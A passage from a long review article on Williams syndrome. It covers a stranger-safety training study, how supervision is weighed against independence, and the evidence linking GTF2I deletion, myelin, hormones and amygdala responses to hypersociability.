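Fisher tried teaching the rule directly. Her participants were 21 people with Williams syndrome, 17 of them men, aged 16 to 48, at a residential summer camp. Their average IQ was about 71, which is high for the syndrome. To see how they behaved with real strangers, Fisher recruited 14 people they had never met. A stranger would approach a participant who was alone and suggest a walk around the campus, offer to buy an ice cream, or ask for help carrying something to a car. If the participant agreed, the stranger pretended to remember an appointment and left. A research assistant watched from out of sight.

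To pass, a participant had to say no and walk at least five steps away. The training also taught participants to tell a trusted adult, but they could pass without doing so. Training took half an hour a day for three days. The trainers explained what a stranger is and what strangers might say, then acted out right and wrong responses. Each person practised five times a day, with praise for correct responses and prompts when they forgot part of one. Ten people trained first while the other eleven waited their turn.

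Before training, the strangers approached participants 32 times. Participants agreed to go 13 times (41%) and passed only 3 times (9%). In most of the other approaches, they said no but stayed where they were. After training, participants agreed to go in 3 of 28 approaches (11%) and passed in 15 (54%). Of the 21 participants, 3 passed at least once before training and 13 did afterwards.

Repeated approaches alone did not teach the waiting group to refuse. Five of its eleven members agreed to go with the first stranger, and five, not all the same people, agreed to go with the second. After their own training, none did. The comparison between the groups when only one had trained is much weaker evidence. Three of the seven trained people whom the strangers managed to approach alone walked away, compared with one of the eleven untrained people, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

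Fisher also had no comparison group without the syndrome, which makes the results before training hard to interpret. Many adults would help a polite stranger carry something to a car, especially on a campus where they felt safe. The improvement after training does show that at least some adults with Williams syndrome can learn to turn down an invitation they would once have accepted, so the parents' failed attempts don't mean that teaching can never work.

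How long the improvement lasts is unknown. The first group was tested with another stranger three days after training, when five of the ten passed and one agreed to go. The participants then went home to different parts of the country, so they could not be followed for longer. In *The Effectiveness of Video Visual Scene Display-Assisted Behavioral Skills Training* (Oğur and Olçay, 2025), three autistic men learned skills for preventing online sexual abuse and still had them two to four weeks later. That is encouraging for the method, but it is limited evidence about people who are unusually eager for company.

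### Where a rule falls short

By the third day of practice, Fisher's participants carried out 99% of the steps correctly, but with real strangers they passed only about half the time. They clearly knew the rule, so something else stopped them from using it.

In practice sessions, the trainer described the scene first, so participants knew when to apply the rule about strangers. On campus, they had to recognise the situation themselves. Fisher suggests that some may have been unsure who belonged to the camp, and that others may have forgotten the rule in the excitement of a restaurant outing. Most people don't have to remember a lesson about strangers, because unease draws their attention to the stranger and gives them a reason to leave. Someone who knows the rule but doesn't feel the unease must recognise the situation and then act against their own inclination, often within seconds.

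This account of the gap is plausible, but the gap alone doesn't prove it. Fisher cites research in which children without the syndrome also failed to do in real life what they had said they would. The participants who failed after training did not have lower IQs than those who passed. One man walked away from a stranger before training and again afterward, but three days later he agreed to go with another. He had the skill, so his lapse looks more like unreliable restraint, or an invitation he found hard to resist, than a failure to learn.

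At the start of training, many participants said they would find it hard to refuse because they didn't want to seem rude or hurt the stranger's feelings. The trainers eased these worries by helping them find gentler wording, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't do that". In 10 of the 28 approaches after training, participants said no but didn't walk away. Fisher's strangers left as soon as they heard a refusal, so some participants may have seen no need to move. A real abuser would probably ask again, and nobody has tested how well a polite refusal works when the stranger asks a second or third time.

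Participants were surprisingly good at the last step, telling a trusted adult about the stranger. They often did this even when they had failed to refuse or walk away, and many told several adults over the rest of the day. In earlier studies, people with other disabilities had found reporting the hardest part to learn. Fisher thinks the participants may have been seeking the praise they got for reporting. If so, they had an approval drive, a tendency to find being liked or praised rewarding in itself. The same drive could make someone agree to help a stranger and then proudly report having met one.

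A rule about strangers also depends on who counts as a stranger. Lough interviewed one adult with Williams syndrome and their parent about the internet. The adult had a broad idea of what a friend was and went online to find more friends, which greatly worried the parent. Someone like this could follow Fisher's rule and still be in danger, because after a few pleasant conversations an online contact would no longer seem like a stranger. This adult would need a rule about what someone must do to count as a friend, which is harder to state and much harder to practise in a role play.

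The rule also offers little protection against a classmate who teases or an acquaintance who keeps borrowing money. *Social vulnerability in Williams syndrome* (Riby, Ridley and colleagues, 2017) includes interviews with a 23-year-old and their parent to illustrate the risks of approaching strangers. Strangers are the most visible danger for such families and the easiest for researchers to stage, but not necessarily the largest.

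### Protection and independence

Supervision is the obvious alternative to teaching. In Ridley's research, parents were more protective when their children were more vulnerable. They were probably responding to the danger, though close protection could also give a young person fewer chances to learn how to handle people.

Supervising adults is harder to do and harder to justify. Lough and Fisher think it essential that a parent or guardian monitor what adults with the syndrome do online, but they also say that adults with intellectual disabilities often want independence and should have it. Only 3 of the internet users in their study said a parent sat with them while they were online, and 8 would agree to keep an online relationship secret from their parents. Stricter monitoring might therefore lead some of them to hide more and so lose the habit of telling someone when things go wrong.

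Isolation is a serious harm too. Riby and colleagues cite research in which more than 70% of adults with Williams syndrome were socially isolated, and only about 30% were independent enough to hold down a job. An adult who learned to refuse all new people would be safer from exploitation but probably lonelier, because friends and employers start out as strangers. Riby and colleagues acknowledge that refusal was the right answer in both of their films, while adults have to judge when it is right to approach someone. Fisher's test has the same weakness, because someone who walked away from everybody, including a new colleague saying hello, would pass it.

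Researchers have asked parents about danger far more often than they have asked people with the syndrome what they want. The adults who spoke to Ridley about friendship emphasised decisions about other people and their own support networks. In Fisher's study, all but one of the campers chose to take the training, and the worry they raised was about being rude. Neither group seems to have rejected help with safety. *Heterogeneity of Autism Characteristics* recommends support that reduces social vulnerability without taking away independence.

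One suggestion from Lough and Fisher fits that aim well. They propose teaching adults always to tell a trusted person where they are, so that someone can find them if they go to meet an online contact. Adults can follow this rule without turning anyone down or appearing rude. Fisher's participants were already keen to tell people about the strangers they met, but they did so afterwards, so training would have to teach them to tell someone before they set off.

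## Which missing genes matter, and what do they change in the brain?

Training helped Fisher's participants turn strangers down, but it probably did little to change how much they wanted to say yes. That desire presumably starts with the missing stretch of chromosome 7. Nearly everyone with Williams syndrome is missing the same genes, so comparing them can't show which losses matter. Researchers have had to rely on the few people with a shorter deletion, and on mice in which they can remove one gene at a time.

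### People with shorter deletions

Shorter deletions help show which genes affect which features. If someone has lost most of the usual genes and has most of the usual features, the features they lack are most likely caused in other people by losing the genes this person kept.

*Is It Williams Syndrome?* (Dai, Bellugi and colleagues, 2009) describes the most informative case, a girl called Subject 5889. Doctors diagnosed her with Williams syndrome at 14 months, but she had sat up and walked at the normal ages, which made them suspect an unusual deletion. Dai and colleagues mapped it with 385,000 short DNA probes along part of chromosome 7. The missing stretch ended about 10,000 base pairs beyond the gene GTF2IRD1, just short of its neighbour and close relative, GTF2I. She had lost one copy of every gene in the region usually deleted in Williams syndrome except GTF2I, which encodes TFII-I,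 a protein that regulates other genes.

The girl had the typical face, a narrowed aorta, high blood pressure and small size. She also did badly at building patterns from blocks, so losing GTF2I isn't necessary for any of those features. But she did not show the intense interest in strangers that Salk Institute researchers saw in toddlers with the full deletion. They had observed her at two and a half and collected questionnaires about her at that age and at four. Dai and colleagues concluded that losing GTF2I may contribute to the interest in strangers.

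This is one child, and friendliness varies a good deal even among people with the usual deletion. She also differed from them in other ways. Her IQ was 78, about 20 points above their average, and her clinical record lists neither anxiety nor a short attention span. Keeping GTF2I could have given her an ordinary social drive or better restraint over a strong one.

In *Gtf2i-encoded transcription factor Tfii-i regulates myelination via Sox10 and Mbp regulatory elements*, Levy, Rokach and colleagues (2025) cite several reports of socially disinhibited people whose unusual deletions do include GTF2I. These cases make coincidence less likely, but most of the people also have an intellectual disability, so the cases don't separate drive from restraint either.

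Brain scans of people with partial deletions point to a different gene, LIMK1. *Mapping Genetically Controlled Neural Circuits of Social Behavior and Visuo-Motor Integration* compared eight people with three patterns of deletion. GTF2I and GTF2IRD1 seemed to affect the size of an area involved in judging space. The size of the amygdala and of the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobe just above the eyes, depended more on the region around LIMK1. Both structures help people decide whom to approach. Subject 5889 had also lost LIMK1 and wasn't over-friendly, so that loss is evidently not enough by itself, though it could add to the effect of losing GTF2I. With only eight people and three patterns, the scans can do little more than suggest this.

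### Common variants of GTF2I

The sequence of GTF2I varies slightly among people without Williams syndrome. If the gene sets how sociable people are, some of these differences might affect personality.

In *Cognitive-behavioral phenotypes of Williams syndrome are associated with genetic variation*, Crespi and Hurd (2014) tested this on 488 Canadian students. They looked at two places in the gene where one letter of DNA varies, chosen because an earlier study had linked them to autism. The students filled in questionnaires about social skills, communication and social anxiety. Crespi and Hurd also created a "Williams syndrome profile" score, which was high in students who combined low social anxiety with poor communication.

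Only this composite score differed clearly between the genetic groups. Students with two copies of the common version scored just under 0.6 standard deviations higher than those with two copies of the rarer one, and the gene accounted for about 2% of the variation among all the students. The same two groups differed by about 0.3 standard deviations in social anxiety alone, and their difference in social skills was close to zero. Students with one copy of each version had the lowest social anxiety, although they should have fallen between the other two groups if each copy of the common version lowered anxiety a little.

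There are several reasons to be cautious about this result. The two variants nearly always occur together, so they amount to one test. Crespi and Hurd analysed six scores for each variant under three assumptions about how the gene acts, which makes 36 tests. Their best result (p = 0.0017) just misses the strict threshold for that many tests (0.0014), though that threshold is too harsh here because the tests overlap heavily and Crespi and Hurd had predicted the direction of the effect. But they hadn't checked whether people with Williams syndrome score high on the Williams syndrome profile.

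Candidate-gene studies, in which researchers pick a plausible gene and look for its effects in a few hundred people, are also generally weak evidence. Many of their findings about personality have disappeared in larger samples, where a single common variant typically explains far less than 2% of the variation in a trait. The students' results are compatible with a role for GTF2I in ordinary sociability, but they would also be unsurprising if it had none.

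### Mice missing part or all of the region

Mice carry nearly the same set of genes on their chromosome 5, so researchers can delete the whole region, half of it or a single gene. They usually measure sociability with the three-chamber test. A mouse starts in the middle of three connected rooms. One side room holds an unfamiliar mouse under a wire cup, and the other holds an object under an identical cup. Normal mice spend more time near the unfamiliar mouse, and researchers call a strain hypersocial if its preference is stronger than normal.

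This test doesn't show why a mouse spends longer with the stranger. The mouse could find company more rewarding, fear strangers less or find objects duller. A separate experiment, in which mice had to work for social contact, addresses this question better.

In 2009 Li and colleagues made two strains of mice, each missing one copy of a different half of the region, and crossed them to produce mice with both deletions. According to Chen and colleagues, mice missing a copy of the half that contains Gtf2i (the mouse version of the gene), whether or not they were also missing the other half, spent more time in the room with another mouse. They also lost more contests in which two mice meet in a narrow tube and one has to back out.

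It is less clear whether losing the other half makes mice more social. Chen and colleagues write that all three strains were unusually interested in a mouse on the far side of a partition, but their summary table lists the strain that kept Gtf2i as not hypersocial. Both could be true if that strain was unusual on one test and normal on the others. Either way, losing the half with Gtf2i had the larger and more consistent effect.

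Both deletions included Limk1, so crossing the two strains also unintentionally left the offspring with no working copy of it, whereas people with the syndrome have one. Victoria Campuzano's laboratory avoided this in 2014 with a single deletion running from Gtf2i to the far end of the region. These complete-deletion mice are hypersocial too. Their brains weigh about 9% less than normal, and their amygdalas are normal in size but have a lower density of cells.

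Bosman, el Azzouzi and colleagues (2025), in *A Del(5Ncf1-Fkbp6) mouse model of Williams syndrome*, made a still longer deletion, like the one in the minority of people who lose 27 genes. These mice also preferred company more strongly than their normal littermates did. In the mice with the deletion, the brain's blood vessels were twisted, down to the smallest arteries, which the loss of the elastin gene could plausibly cause. Bosman and colleagues suggest that poor vessels may contribute to the psychological features of the syndrome. But they did not test whether the vessels affect sociability, and people with a fault in the elastin gene alone don't have the typical personality, so vessels are unlikely to be its main cause.

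Martin, Iceberg and Allaf (2017) report in *Consistent hypersocial behavior in mice carrying a deletion of Gtf2i* that removing one copy of Gtf2i alone makes mice hypersocial. It is harder to tell whether losing Gtf2i accounts for all of the hypersocial behaviour in animals that have lost the other genes too.

Researchers can test which genes matter by restoring them individually in mice with the complete deletion. Nygaard, Maloney and colleagues (2023), in *Extensive characterization of a Williams syndrome murine model*, restored Gtf2ird1. The mice did better on some tests of movement and sensation but remained just as social. In another experiment, researchers used a virus to deliver Gtf2i. *Deletion of Gtf2i via Systemic Administration of AAV-PHP.eB Virus Increases Social Behavior* (Ophir, Levy and colleagues, 2023) says this reduced the mice's anxiety and improved their sociability, presumably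 by lowering it towards normal. This is strong evidence for Gtf2i, because the mice were still missing a copy of every other gene in the region.

There is also evidence against a one-gene account. Chen and colleagues list mice missing one copy of Gtf2ird1 alone as hypersocial, even though restoring that gene makes no difference when Gtf2i is still missing. Losing either gene may be enough to raise sociability, in which case replacing only one would not always lower it. The partition test and the human brain scans also hint that genes further along contribute. In stem cells made from people with the syndrome, GTF2I explains only about 10% to 20% of the altered gene activity, although most of those changes may have nothing to do with social behaviour.

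Loss of GTF2I is therefore the best-supported single cause of the friendliness, but probably not the only one. At least in mice, it seems to raise interest in others but not concern for them. *Unaltered empathy-related behaviors in Williams–Beuren syndrome mouse models* (Cha and colleagues, 2026) found no change in behaviours related to empathy.

### From Gtf2i to myelin

TFII-I switches other genes on or off in many kinds of cell, so knowing that its gene matters doesn't explain what goes wrong in the brain. In 2019, researchers in Israel and the United States published an experiment that traced one possible route from the missing gene to changes in the brain.

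Mouse embryos without any Gtf2i die, so the researchers removed the gene only from the excitatory neurons of the forebrain, which prompt other neurons to fire. They bred mice with a short marker sequence on each side of Gtf2i. Starting about halfway through pregnancy, only the forebrain's excitatory neurons produced an enzyme that cut out the DNA between the markers. These neurons lost both copies of the gene, whereas people with Williams syndrome keep one copy in every cell.

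The mice had lighter brains and a thinner cortex. They stayed close to unfamiliar mice for longer, preferred a stranger to an object more strongly than their littermates did, and lost more tube-test contests. They were also more anxious in open spaces. Losing one gene from one class of cell was enough to produce both strong sociability and anxiety about other things, a combination that resembles the human pattern.

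The researchers then measured gene activity in the cortex. Of the 26 genes with reduced activity, 18 were involved in myelin, the fatty insulation that wraps nerve fibres and speeds up their signals. This was surprising because the cells that make myelin, called oligodendrocytes, still had Gtf2i. Under the microscope, the mice had a normal number of immature oligodendrocytes but too few mature ones. Fewer of their nerve fibres had myelin, and the myelin was thinner. Signals also took longer to cross from one side of the brain to the other. Neurons without Gtf2i apparently fail to send oligodendrocytes a signal they need to mature, though nobody has identified it.

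Losing Gtf2i could cause thin myelin and high sociability separately, so the researchers used two drugs to test whether the thin myelin causes the sociability. The first, 4-aminopyridine, blocks potassium channels in nerve fibres, which helps signals travel along poorly insulated ones. A single dose returned both the signal speed and the mice's preference for company to normal. The second, clemastine, is an allergy medicine that helps oligodendrocytes mature. After two weeks of it, the mice had a normal number of oligodendrocytes, thicker myelin and a normal preference for company.

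The 4-aminopyridine result is the more striking of the two. If one dose can undo the behaviour within a single session, losing the gene can't have permanently wired the brain for high sociability. An ongoing fault in how signals travel must be sustaining the behaviour, at least in these mice.

Neither drug acts only on myelin, however. 4-aminopyridine changes how neurons fire throughout the brain. The main clemastine comparison included mice without the gene, with and without the drug, but only untreated normal mice, so it can't rule out that clemastine makes any mouse less interested in company. In a later study from the same laboratory, *Neuronal deletion of Gtf2i results in developmental microglial alterations*, Bar, Fischer and colleagues (2024) found that the brain's immune cells, the microglia, were overactive in newborn mice of this strain and consumed more myelin in a dish. Treatment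 with clemastine from the fourth day of life reduced a marker of these cells, so the drug may work partly through them.

The researchers also examined mice that had lost one copy of Gtf2i in every cell, as people with Williams syndrome have. These mice were also more social and more anxious and had thinner myelin, so it matters less than it first seems that other mice in the study had lost both copies. But the drug experiments used only the mice that had lost both.

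The researchers also examined postmortem frontal cortex from three people with Williams syndrome and three or four people without it. The tissue from people with the syndrome had fewer mature oligodendrocytes and thinner myelin, and 19% of the genes with altered activity were related to myelin. Three brains are a very small sample, but they show that the thin myelin isn't limited to mice.

### Sociability without thin myelin

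The same Tel Aviv laboratory has since produced two kinds of hypersocial mice with normal or thick myelin, which is evidence against thin myelin causing the sociability.

Ophir and colleagues removed Gtf2i after birth by injecting newborn mice with a virus carrying a gene-cutting enzyme, under a control sequence that becomes active in excitatory neurons around the third week of life. The virus reached about 40% of the neurons in the cortex. From the age of one month, the treated mice preferred company more strongly than mice given a harmless version of the virus. But the researchers found no change in the number of oligodendrocytes or in the activity of three myelin genes.

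They point out that 40% of neurons might be enough to alter behaviour but too few to produce a measurable change in myelin. That is a reasonable defence, but it means either that a very small change in myelin is enough to alter sociability or that the neurons affect it in some other way.

The experiment also shows that Gtf2i keeps influencing social behaviour after the brain has formed. This is encouraging for treating the effects of the deletion, because intervening before birth would be difficult. But the gene is most active in the first two weeks of a mouse's life, so the period in which a treatment works best could still be short.

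Other results from these mice are harder to interpret. They spent more time than normal mice at the edges of an open box, which suggests anxiety, but also more time on the exposed parts of a raised maze, which suggests less anxiety. They moved much more than normal mice in both tests. Given a choice between a familiar mouse and a new one, they showed no preference, while normal mice went to the new one. Ophir and colleagues read this as a possible problem with memory or recognition. It might also mean that familiarity matters less to these mice, as many parents say of their children with Williams syndrome.

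Levy and colleagues found stronger evidence against the idea that slow signals cause high sociability. They removed both copies of Gtf2i from the cells that make myelin in mice and left the gene intact in neurons. The myelin became thicker, signals crossed the brain in 3.9 milliseconds instead of 4.8, and the mice balanced better on a rotating rod. The mice were also more social than normal, although the idea predicts that faster signals would make them less social. They spent 1.8 times as long with the stranger as with the object, compared with about 1.5 times for normal mice.

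The opposite effects on myelin fit what TFII-I does in each type of cell. In mature oligodendrocytes, the protein attaches to DNA that controls Mbp, the gene for a main ingredient of myelin, and to two stretches of DNA that touch the starting point of Sox10, a gene that turns on other myelin genes. Removing TFII-I made both genes more active, so it seems to suppress them in these cells. In neurons, it somehow helps oligodendrocytes mature. People with Williams syndrome have half the usual dose of TFII-I in both kinds of cell, so the two effects should partly cancel. The thin myelin in the human tissue, and in mice with one copy of the gene, suggests that the effect from neurons is stronger.

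| Cells that lost Gtf2i | Copies lost | Effect on myelin | Preference for company |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cells | One | Thinner | Stronger |
| Excitatory forebrain neurons, before birth | Both | Thinner | Stronger |
| Excitatory neurons, after birth (Ophir and colleagues) | Both, in about 40% of cortical neurons | No change found | Stronger |
| Myelin-making cells (Levy and colleagues) | Both | Thicker | Stronger |

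Levy and colleagues conclude that reducing Gtf2i makes mice more sociable regardless of the cell type involved or the effect on myelin. The myelin account could still hold if social behaviour depends on precise timing between brain regions, so that signals arriving too early do as much harm as signals arriving too late. But no study so far has tested that idea directly, and it explains little because it fits thick, thin and normal myelin equally well.

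To target the right cells, Levy and colleagues used a strain in which the gene-cutting enzyme replaces one copy of Cnp, another myelin gene, but the normal mice in the comparison had both copies. Some of the difference in sociability could therefore come from Cnp. Comparing mice that all carry the enzyme would show whether it does. The effect was also modest (p = 0.035).

Thin myelin therefore looks like a real feature of Williams syndrome. It may contribute to the friendliness, but it doesn't seem necessary for it. Most of this evidence, however, comes from one laboratory and its collaborators, using the same three-chamber test.

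A treatment is still a long way off. Chen and colleagues list drugs that ease anxiety or improve attention in people with the syndrome, but in 2026 they still describe effective therapies as unavailable. Clemastine and 4-aminopyridine are already approved for other uses in people, which makes trials easier to start. A trial would need to measure judgement and loneliness as well as sociability.

### Oxytocin and vasopressin

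A different explanation involves the hormones oxytocin and vasopressin, which the brain both uses itself and releases into the blood. They affect bonding and parental care in many mammals. In *Oxytocin and Vasopressin Are Dysregulated in Williams Syndrome* (2012), Dai, Carter and colleagues measured both hormones in 13 adults with the syndrome and 8 without it.

Each participant lay alone in a quiet room with a thin tube in a vein for repeated blood samples. After two baseline samples, participants listened to a piece of music they loved and later put one hand in cold water. At baseline, median oxytocin was about three times as high in the people with Williams syndrome (538 picograms per millilitre) as in those without it (181). Vasopressin was 1.3 times as high, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

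The responses to music and cold water were more mixed. Oxytocin typically peaked 38% above baseline during or just after the music in the people with the syndrome and 24% above it in the comparison group, but this difference was not significant. After the cold water, the peaks were 26% and 4% above baseline, a significant difference. The largest increases all came from six people with the syndrome, so an exaggerated response may occur only in a subgroup.

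Among 11 people with Williams syndrome, those with more oxytocin were more willing to approach strangers in photographs (a correlation of 0.85 with a summary score based mainly on those ratings). They also had worse everyday social and communication skills. If both links are real, higher oxytocin goes with seeking contact but not with handling it well. Julie Korenberg, who led the study, similarly warned in the Salk Institute's *"Trust" hormone oxytocin found at heart of rare genetic disorder* (2012) that calling oxytocin "the love hormone" may go too far.

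Correlations that strong in 11 people are usually overestimates, and the researchers had collected some of the behavioural scores up to three years before they drew the blood. The threefold difference also fell to about twofold when the comparison was with a second group without the syndrome, whom the same laboratory had tested with the same method. The team measured the hormones in unpurified blood, where other molecules can raise the readings. The level in the blood is also an uncertain guide to what oxytocin is doing in the brain.

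Even if the levels are right, it isn't clear how the deletion would raise them. None of the missing genes makes oxytocin, vasopressin or their receptors. Haas and Smith (2015), in *Oxytocin, vasopressin, and Williams syndrome*, found no evidence that any of the usual missing genes acts directly on either hormone. They propose an indirect route through chemical tags on DNA that affect how active a gene is, and report that the gene for the oxytocin receptor is unusually active in people with the syndrome. High oxytocin could also result from the condition, through anxiety or a lifetime of unusually frequent social contact. To show that oxytocin causes the friendliness, researchers would have to reduce its effect and see whether people with the syndrome, or at least mice with the deletion, become less eager for company.

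### The endocannabinoid system

Endocannabinoids are the brain's own versions of the active chemicals in cannabis, and neurons use them to turn down the signals they receive. Researchers gave complete-deletion mice a drug called JZL184, which blocks an enzyme that breaks down one of these chemicals. Chen and colleagues report that the mice's social behaviour and memory were normal after two weeks of daily injections.

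This experiment has one advantage over the clemastine work, because its mice had the same kind of deletion as people, with one copy left of each affected gene. But three drugs with quite different targets (potassium channels, oligodendrocytes and endocannabinoids) have each brought hypersocial mice back to normal, so a drug's success proves little about the cause. The drugs may act at different points along a single pathway, or the preference for company in the three-chamber test may simply be easy to lower. Giving each drug to mice that are highly social for an unrelated reason would be a useful check.

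### Neurons grown from patients' cells

Mouse studies can't show whether human neurons are affected in the same way. Researchers can now take skin, blood or tooth cells from people with Williams syndrome, turn them back into stem cells and grow neurons from those. They can also let the stem cells form organoids, tiny clumps of tissue that develop somewhat like the early human brain.

Cells grown this way differ from ordinary ones at several stages. Chen and colleagues report that the cells that produce neurons multiply and mature abnormally, and that organoids with the deletion contain an unusual mix of cell types. Neurons of the deep layers of the cortex have unusual shapes, similar to those in postmortem brains from people with the syndrome. These abnormalities therefore seem to begin early in development, well before most myelin forms.

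A finding in human neurons conflicts with the mouse work. In 2015, Khattak and colleagues found that cortical neurons from people with Williams syndrome took longer than normal to recover after each electrical pulse, because too little current passed through their potassium channels. Researchers saw no such change in the cells they tested from mice without Gtf2i in their forebrain neurons, or from mice with a single copy of the gene. The discrepancy may come from one of the other missing genes, a difference between species, or growing cells in a dish. It matters for treatment because 4-aminopyridine blocks potassium channels, so the drug might make the problem worse in human neurons whose potassium currents are already weak.

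Organoids are also seriously limited because the usual kinds contain no oligodendrocytes, microglia or blood vessels, which are involved in three of the proposed explanations for the friendliness. Chen and colleagues recommend adding the missing cells, which would let researchers test whether human neurons with one copy of GTF2I hold back the growth of myelin. But organoids can't show social behaviour, so linking any of these changes to behaviour will still depend on studies of animals and people with the syndrome.

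## Is the social drive stronger, or are fear and restraint weaker?

Mice that lose a copy of Gtf2i spend more time near other mice, and people who lose a copy of the whole region containing that gene approach strangers more readily. Neither finding shows how their motives have changed. People with Williams syndrome could find company more rewarding than others do, fear strangers less, or feel the usual mixture of attraction and wariness but have trouble holding back. Their social drive could also respond to too wide a range of people. That possibility doesn't fit neatly into any one of these explanations, because a stranger who feels as welcome as a friend is both more rewarding and less frightening.

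### What each account predicts

If people with Williams syndrome find company more rewarding than other people do, they should work harder for it, even when it is the company of family and old friends, and they should respond unusually strongly to smiles and praise.

If weak social fear explains why people with Williams syndrome are so sociable, they should differ from other people mainly in how they treat strangers, since most people aren't afraid of their families. They should also react less than usual to angry faces, but be as afraid of spiders and heights as anyone else. Weak fear gives no reason to expect them to make extra effort to reach someone who was never frightening.

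If weak response inhibition explains the social approach, people with Williams syndrome should also have difficulty with tasks that involve no people, such as pressing a key for one letter but not for another. They should judge whether to approach a stranger in a photograph as well as anyone else, because they have time to think, but they might still walk up to the same person in the street. Little and colleagues describe a similar pattern in patients with frontal lobe damage, who know they shouldn't approach strangers but do it anyway.

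Researchers usually contrast an "amygdala hypothesis" with a "frontal lobe hypothesis", but the division is slightly misleading. The amygdala responds to rewards as well as threats, so an unusual amygdala could strengthen social reward or weaken social fear. Parts of the frontal lobe also help regulate the amygdala, so a frontal lobe impairment could weaken fear as well as restraint.

### Why approach rates cannot decide

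Signal detection theory describes how people make decisions from unreliable evidence. It shows why researchers can't choose between these accounts by counting how many strangers someone approaches.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each stranger's apparent safety can be scored. Safe strangers average 1.5 and dangerous ones average 0, and each group's scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The scores overlap, so some strangers in each group give the wrong impression. An ordinary person approaches anyone who scores above 0.75, halfway between the two averages. Any one of three changes would raise the share of dangerous strangers that person approaches from 23% to 60%.

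| Invented case | Share of safe strangers they approach | Share of dangerous strangers they approach |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary person, threshold 0.75 | 77% | 23% |
| Lower threshold, −0.25 | 96% | 60% |
| Misreads dangerous strangers, who seem to average 1.0 | 77% | 60% |
| Ordinary threshold, but fails to hold back 48% of the time | 88% | 60% |

The last person judges strangers as well as the ordinary person does, but goes ahead about half the time after deciding not to.

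A researcher who recorded only approaches to dangerous strangers would see no difference between these three people. Also recording approaches to safe strangers helps, because misreading danger leaves that rate unchanged while a lower threshold raises it. But distinguishing a rate of 88% from one of 96% requires a large sample, and most experiments on Williams syndrome have fewer than 40 participants with the condition.

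Even perfect measurements of both rates could not separate reward from fear. Suppose half of all strangers are dangerous, meeting a safe one brings a benefit B, and meeting a dangerous one has a felt cost C. To do best on average, a person should approach anyone who scores above

0.75 + ln(C/B) / 1.5

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the cost and the benefit are equal, the logarithm is zero and the threshold is 0.75. For the threshold to fall to −0.25, C/B has to fall to 0.22. That happens if company becomes about 4.5 times as rewarding, or if danger feels only 22% as bad. The two people would approach exactly the same strangers. So would someone with ordinary feelings who believed that safe strangers were 4.5 times as common as dangerous ones.

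To tell whether the social drive is stronger or fear is weaker, researchers have to measure something besides how readily someone approaches people, such as the brain's response to a threat or the effort the person makes to get company.

### Threatening faces and threatening scenes

Much of the case for weak social fear comes from a brain-imaging experiment reported in *Neural correlates of genetically abnormal social cognition in Williams syndrome* (2005). Meyer-Lindenberg, Hariri and colleagues used functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity, to scan 13 people with the syndrome who had normal IQs and a comparison group of the same age, sex and IQ.

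In one task, participants saw an angry or frightened face and chose which of two other faces showed the same emotion. In another, they matched pictures of threatening scenes. The scenes included a burning building and a plane crash, with no people visible, according to *Scientists Uncover New Clues About Brain Function in Human Behavior* (2005), a press release from the US National Institute of Mental Health. Matching circles and ellipses served as a baseline.

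The amygdala responded more strongly to the faces than to the scenes in the comparison group, but more strongly to the scenes in the people with Williams syndrome. Their response to the faces was weaker than the comparison group's, and their response to the scenes was stronger. The overall response was about the same in both groups, so the amygdala was not underactive in general. This fits the anxiety seen in the syndrome, which is mostly about things other than people.

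But the faces task was harder than the scenes task, because all three faces belonged to different people, while the matching scenes were identical. Muñoz, Meyer-Lindenberg and colleagues (2010), in *Abnormalities in neural processing of emotional stimuli in Williams syndrome*, therefore gave the same participants a more demanding task with the same scenes. The unusually strong response to the scenes remained. This supports the finding about non-social fear, but the fear-based explanation of friendliness depends on the weak response to faces, which the new task didn't test.

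The 2005 experiment also suggested a link between fear and restraint. In the comparison group, activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, which helps people weigh social rewards and adjust their behaviour, was strongly and negatively correlated with activity in the amygdala. The researchers found no such correlation in the people with Williams syndrome. *Regional Brain Differences in Cortical Thickness, Surface Area and Subcortical Volume* cites a later scan that found less intact nerve tracts between the two regions. Meyer-Lindenberg and colleagues suggest that a frontal fault present from birth leaves the amygdala poorly regulated, which weakens social fear. If so, the fear and restraint accounts describe two effects of one fault. But a correlation can't show which region controls the other, and the participants with Williams syndrome were unusual in not having an intellectual disability, as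 most people with the syndrome do.

### Weak fear and approach to strangers

If weak social fear makes people approach strangers, those with the weakest response to threat should approach most readily. *Individual differences in social behavior predict amygdala response to fearful facial expressions* (Haas, Hoeft and colleagues, 2010) tested this in 12 adults with Williams syndrome. In the scanner, the participants saw fearful, happy and neutral faces and scrambled images. They only had to say whether each picture was male, female or scrambled, so the task did not draw attention to the emotions. Parents filled in the Salk Institute questionnaire about the participants' behaviour.

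One study compared three ideas about the amygdala's role in Williams syndrome. If the amygdala drives sociability in general, its response to all faces should correlate with how readily people approach others of every kind. If it drives emotional warmth, its response to happy and fearful faces should correlate with parents' ratings of warmth and empathy. If the syndrome involves social fearlessness, people with a weaker response to fearful faces should approach strangers more readily. Only the third correlation was statistically significant. The less the left amygdala responded to fearful faces, the more readily the person approached strangers, with a correlation of −0.89.

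The true correlation is probably much weaker. The figure comes from the point in the amygdala where the link was strongest, and choosing that point tends to exaggerate the correlation, especially with only 12 people. The small sample also makes the two failed tests inconclusive. At its own strongest point, the link with emotional warmth accounted for about half of the variation between people and still didn't reach significance. The study also had no comparison group.

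Fearful faces are also an odd way to test whether someone is afraid of strangers. Capitão, Sampaio and colleagues (2011) point out in *Williams syndrome hypersociability* that a fearful face signals danger somewhere else, while an angry face signals danger from the person showing it. A weak response to fearful faces might mean that a person is slow to notice warnings from others, which is not quite the same as finding others unthreatening.

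A 2011 comparison at Vanderbilt University makes it less likely that this weak response is unique to Williams syndrome. Jennifer Blackford and colleagues compared people with the syndrome with two other groups, one highly sociable and one with strong non-social fears. *Focus of fear in Williams syndrome* reports that people with the syndrome had a stronger amygdala response to pictures such as spiders than even the fearful group did. Their response to fearful social pictures was in proportion to their sociability. So the deletion may produce a weak response that other outgoing people have without it. The weak response may also result from being sociable, since someone who has enjoyed thousands of meetings with strangers has had many chances to lose any fear of them.

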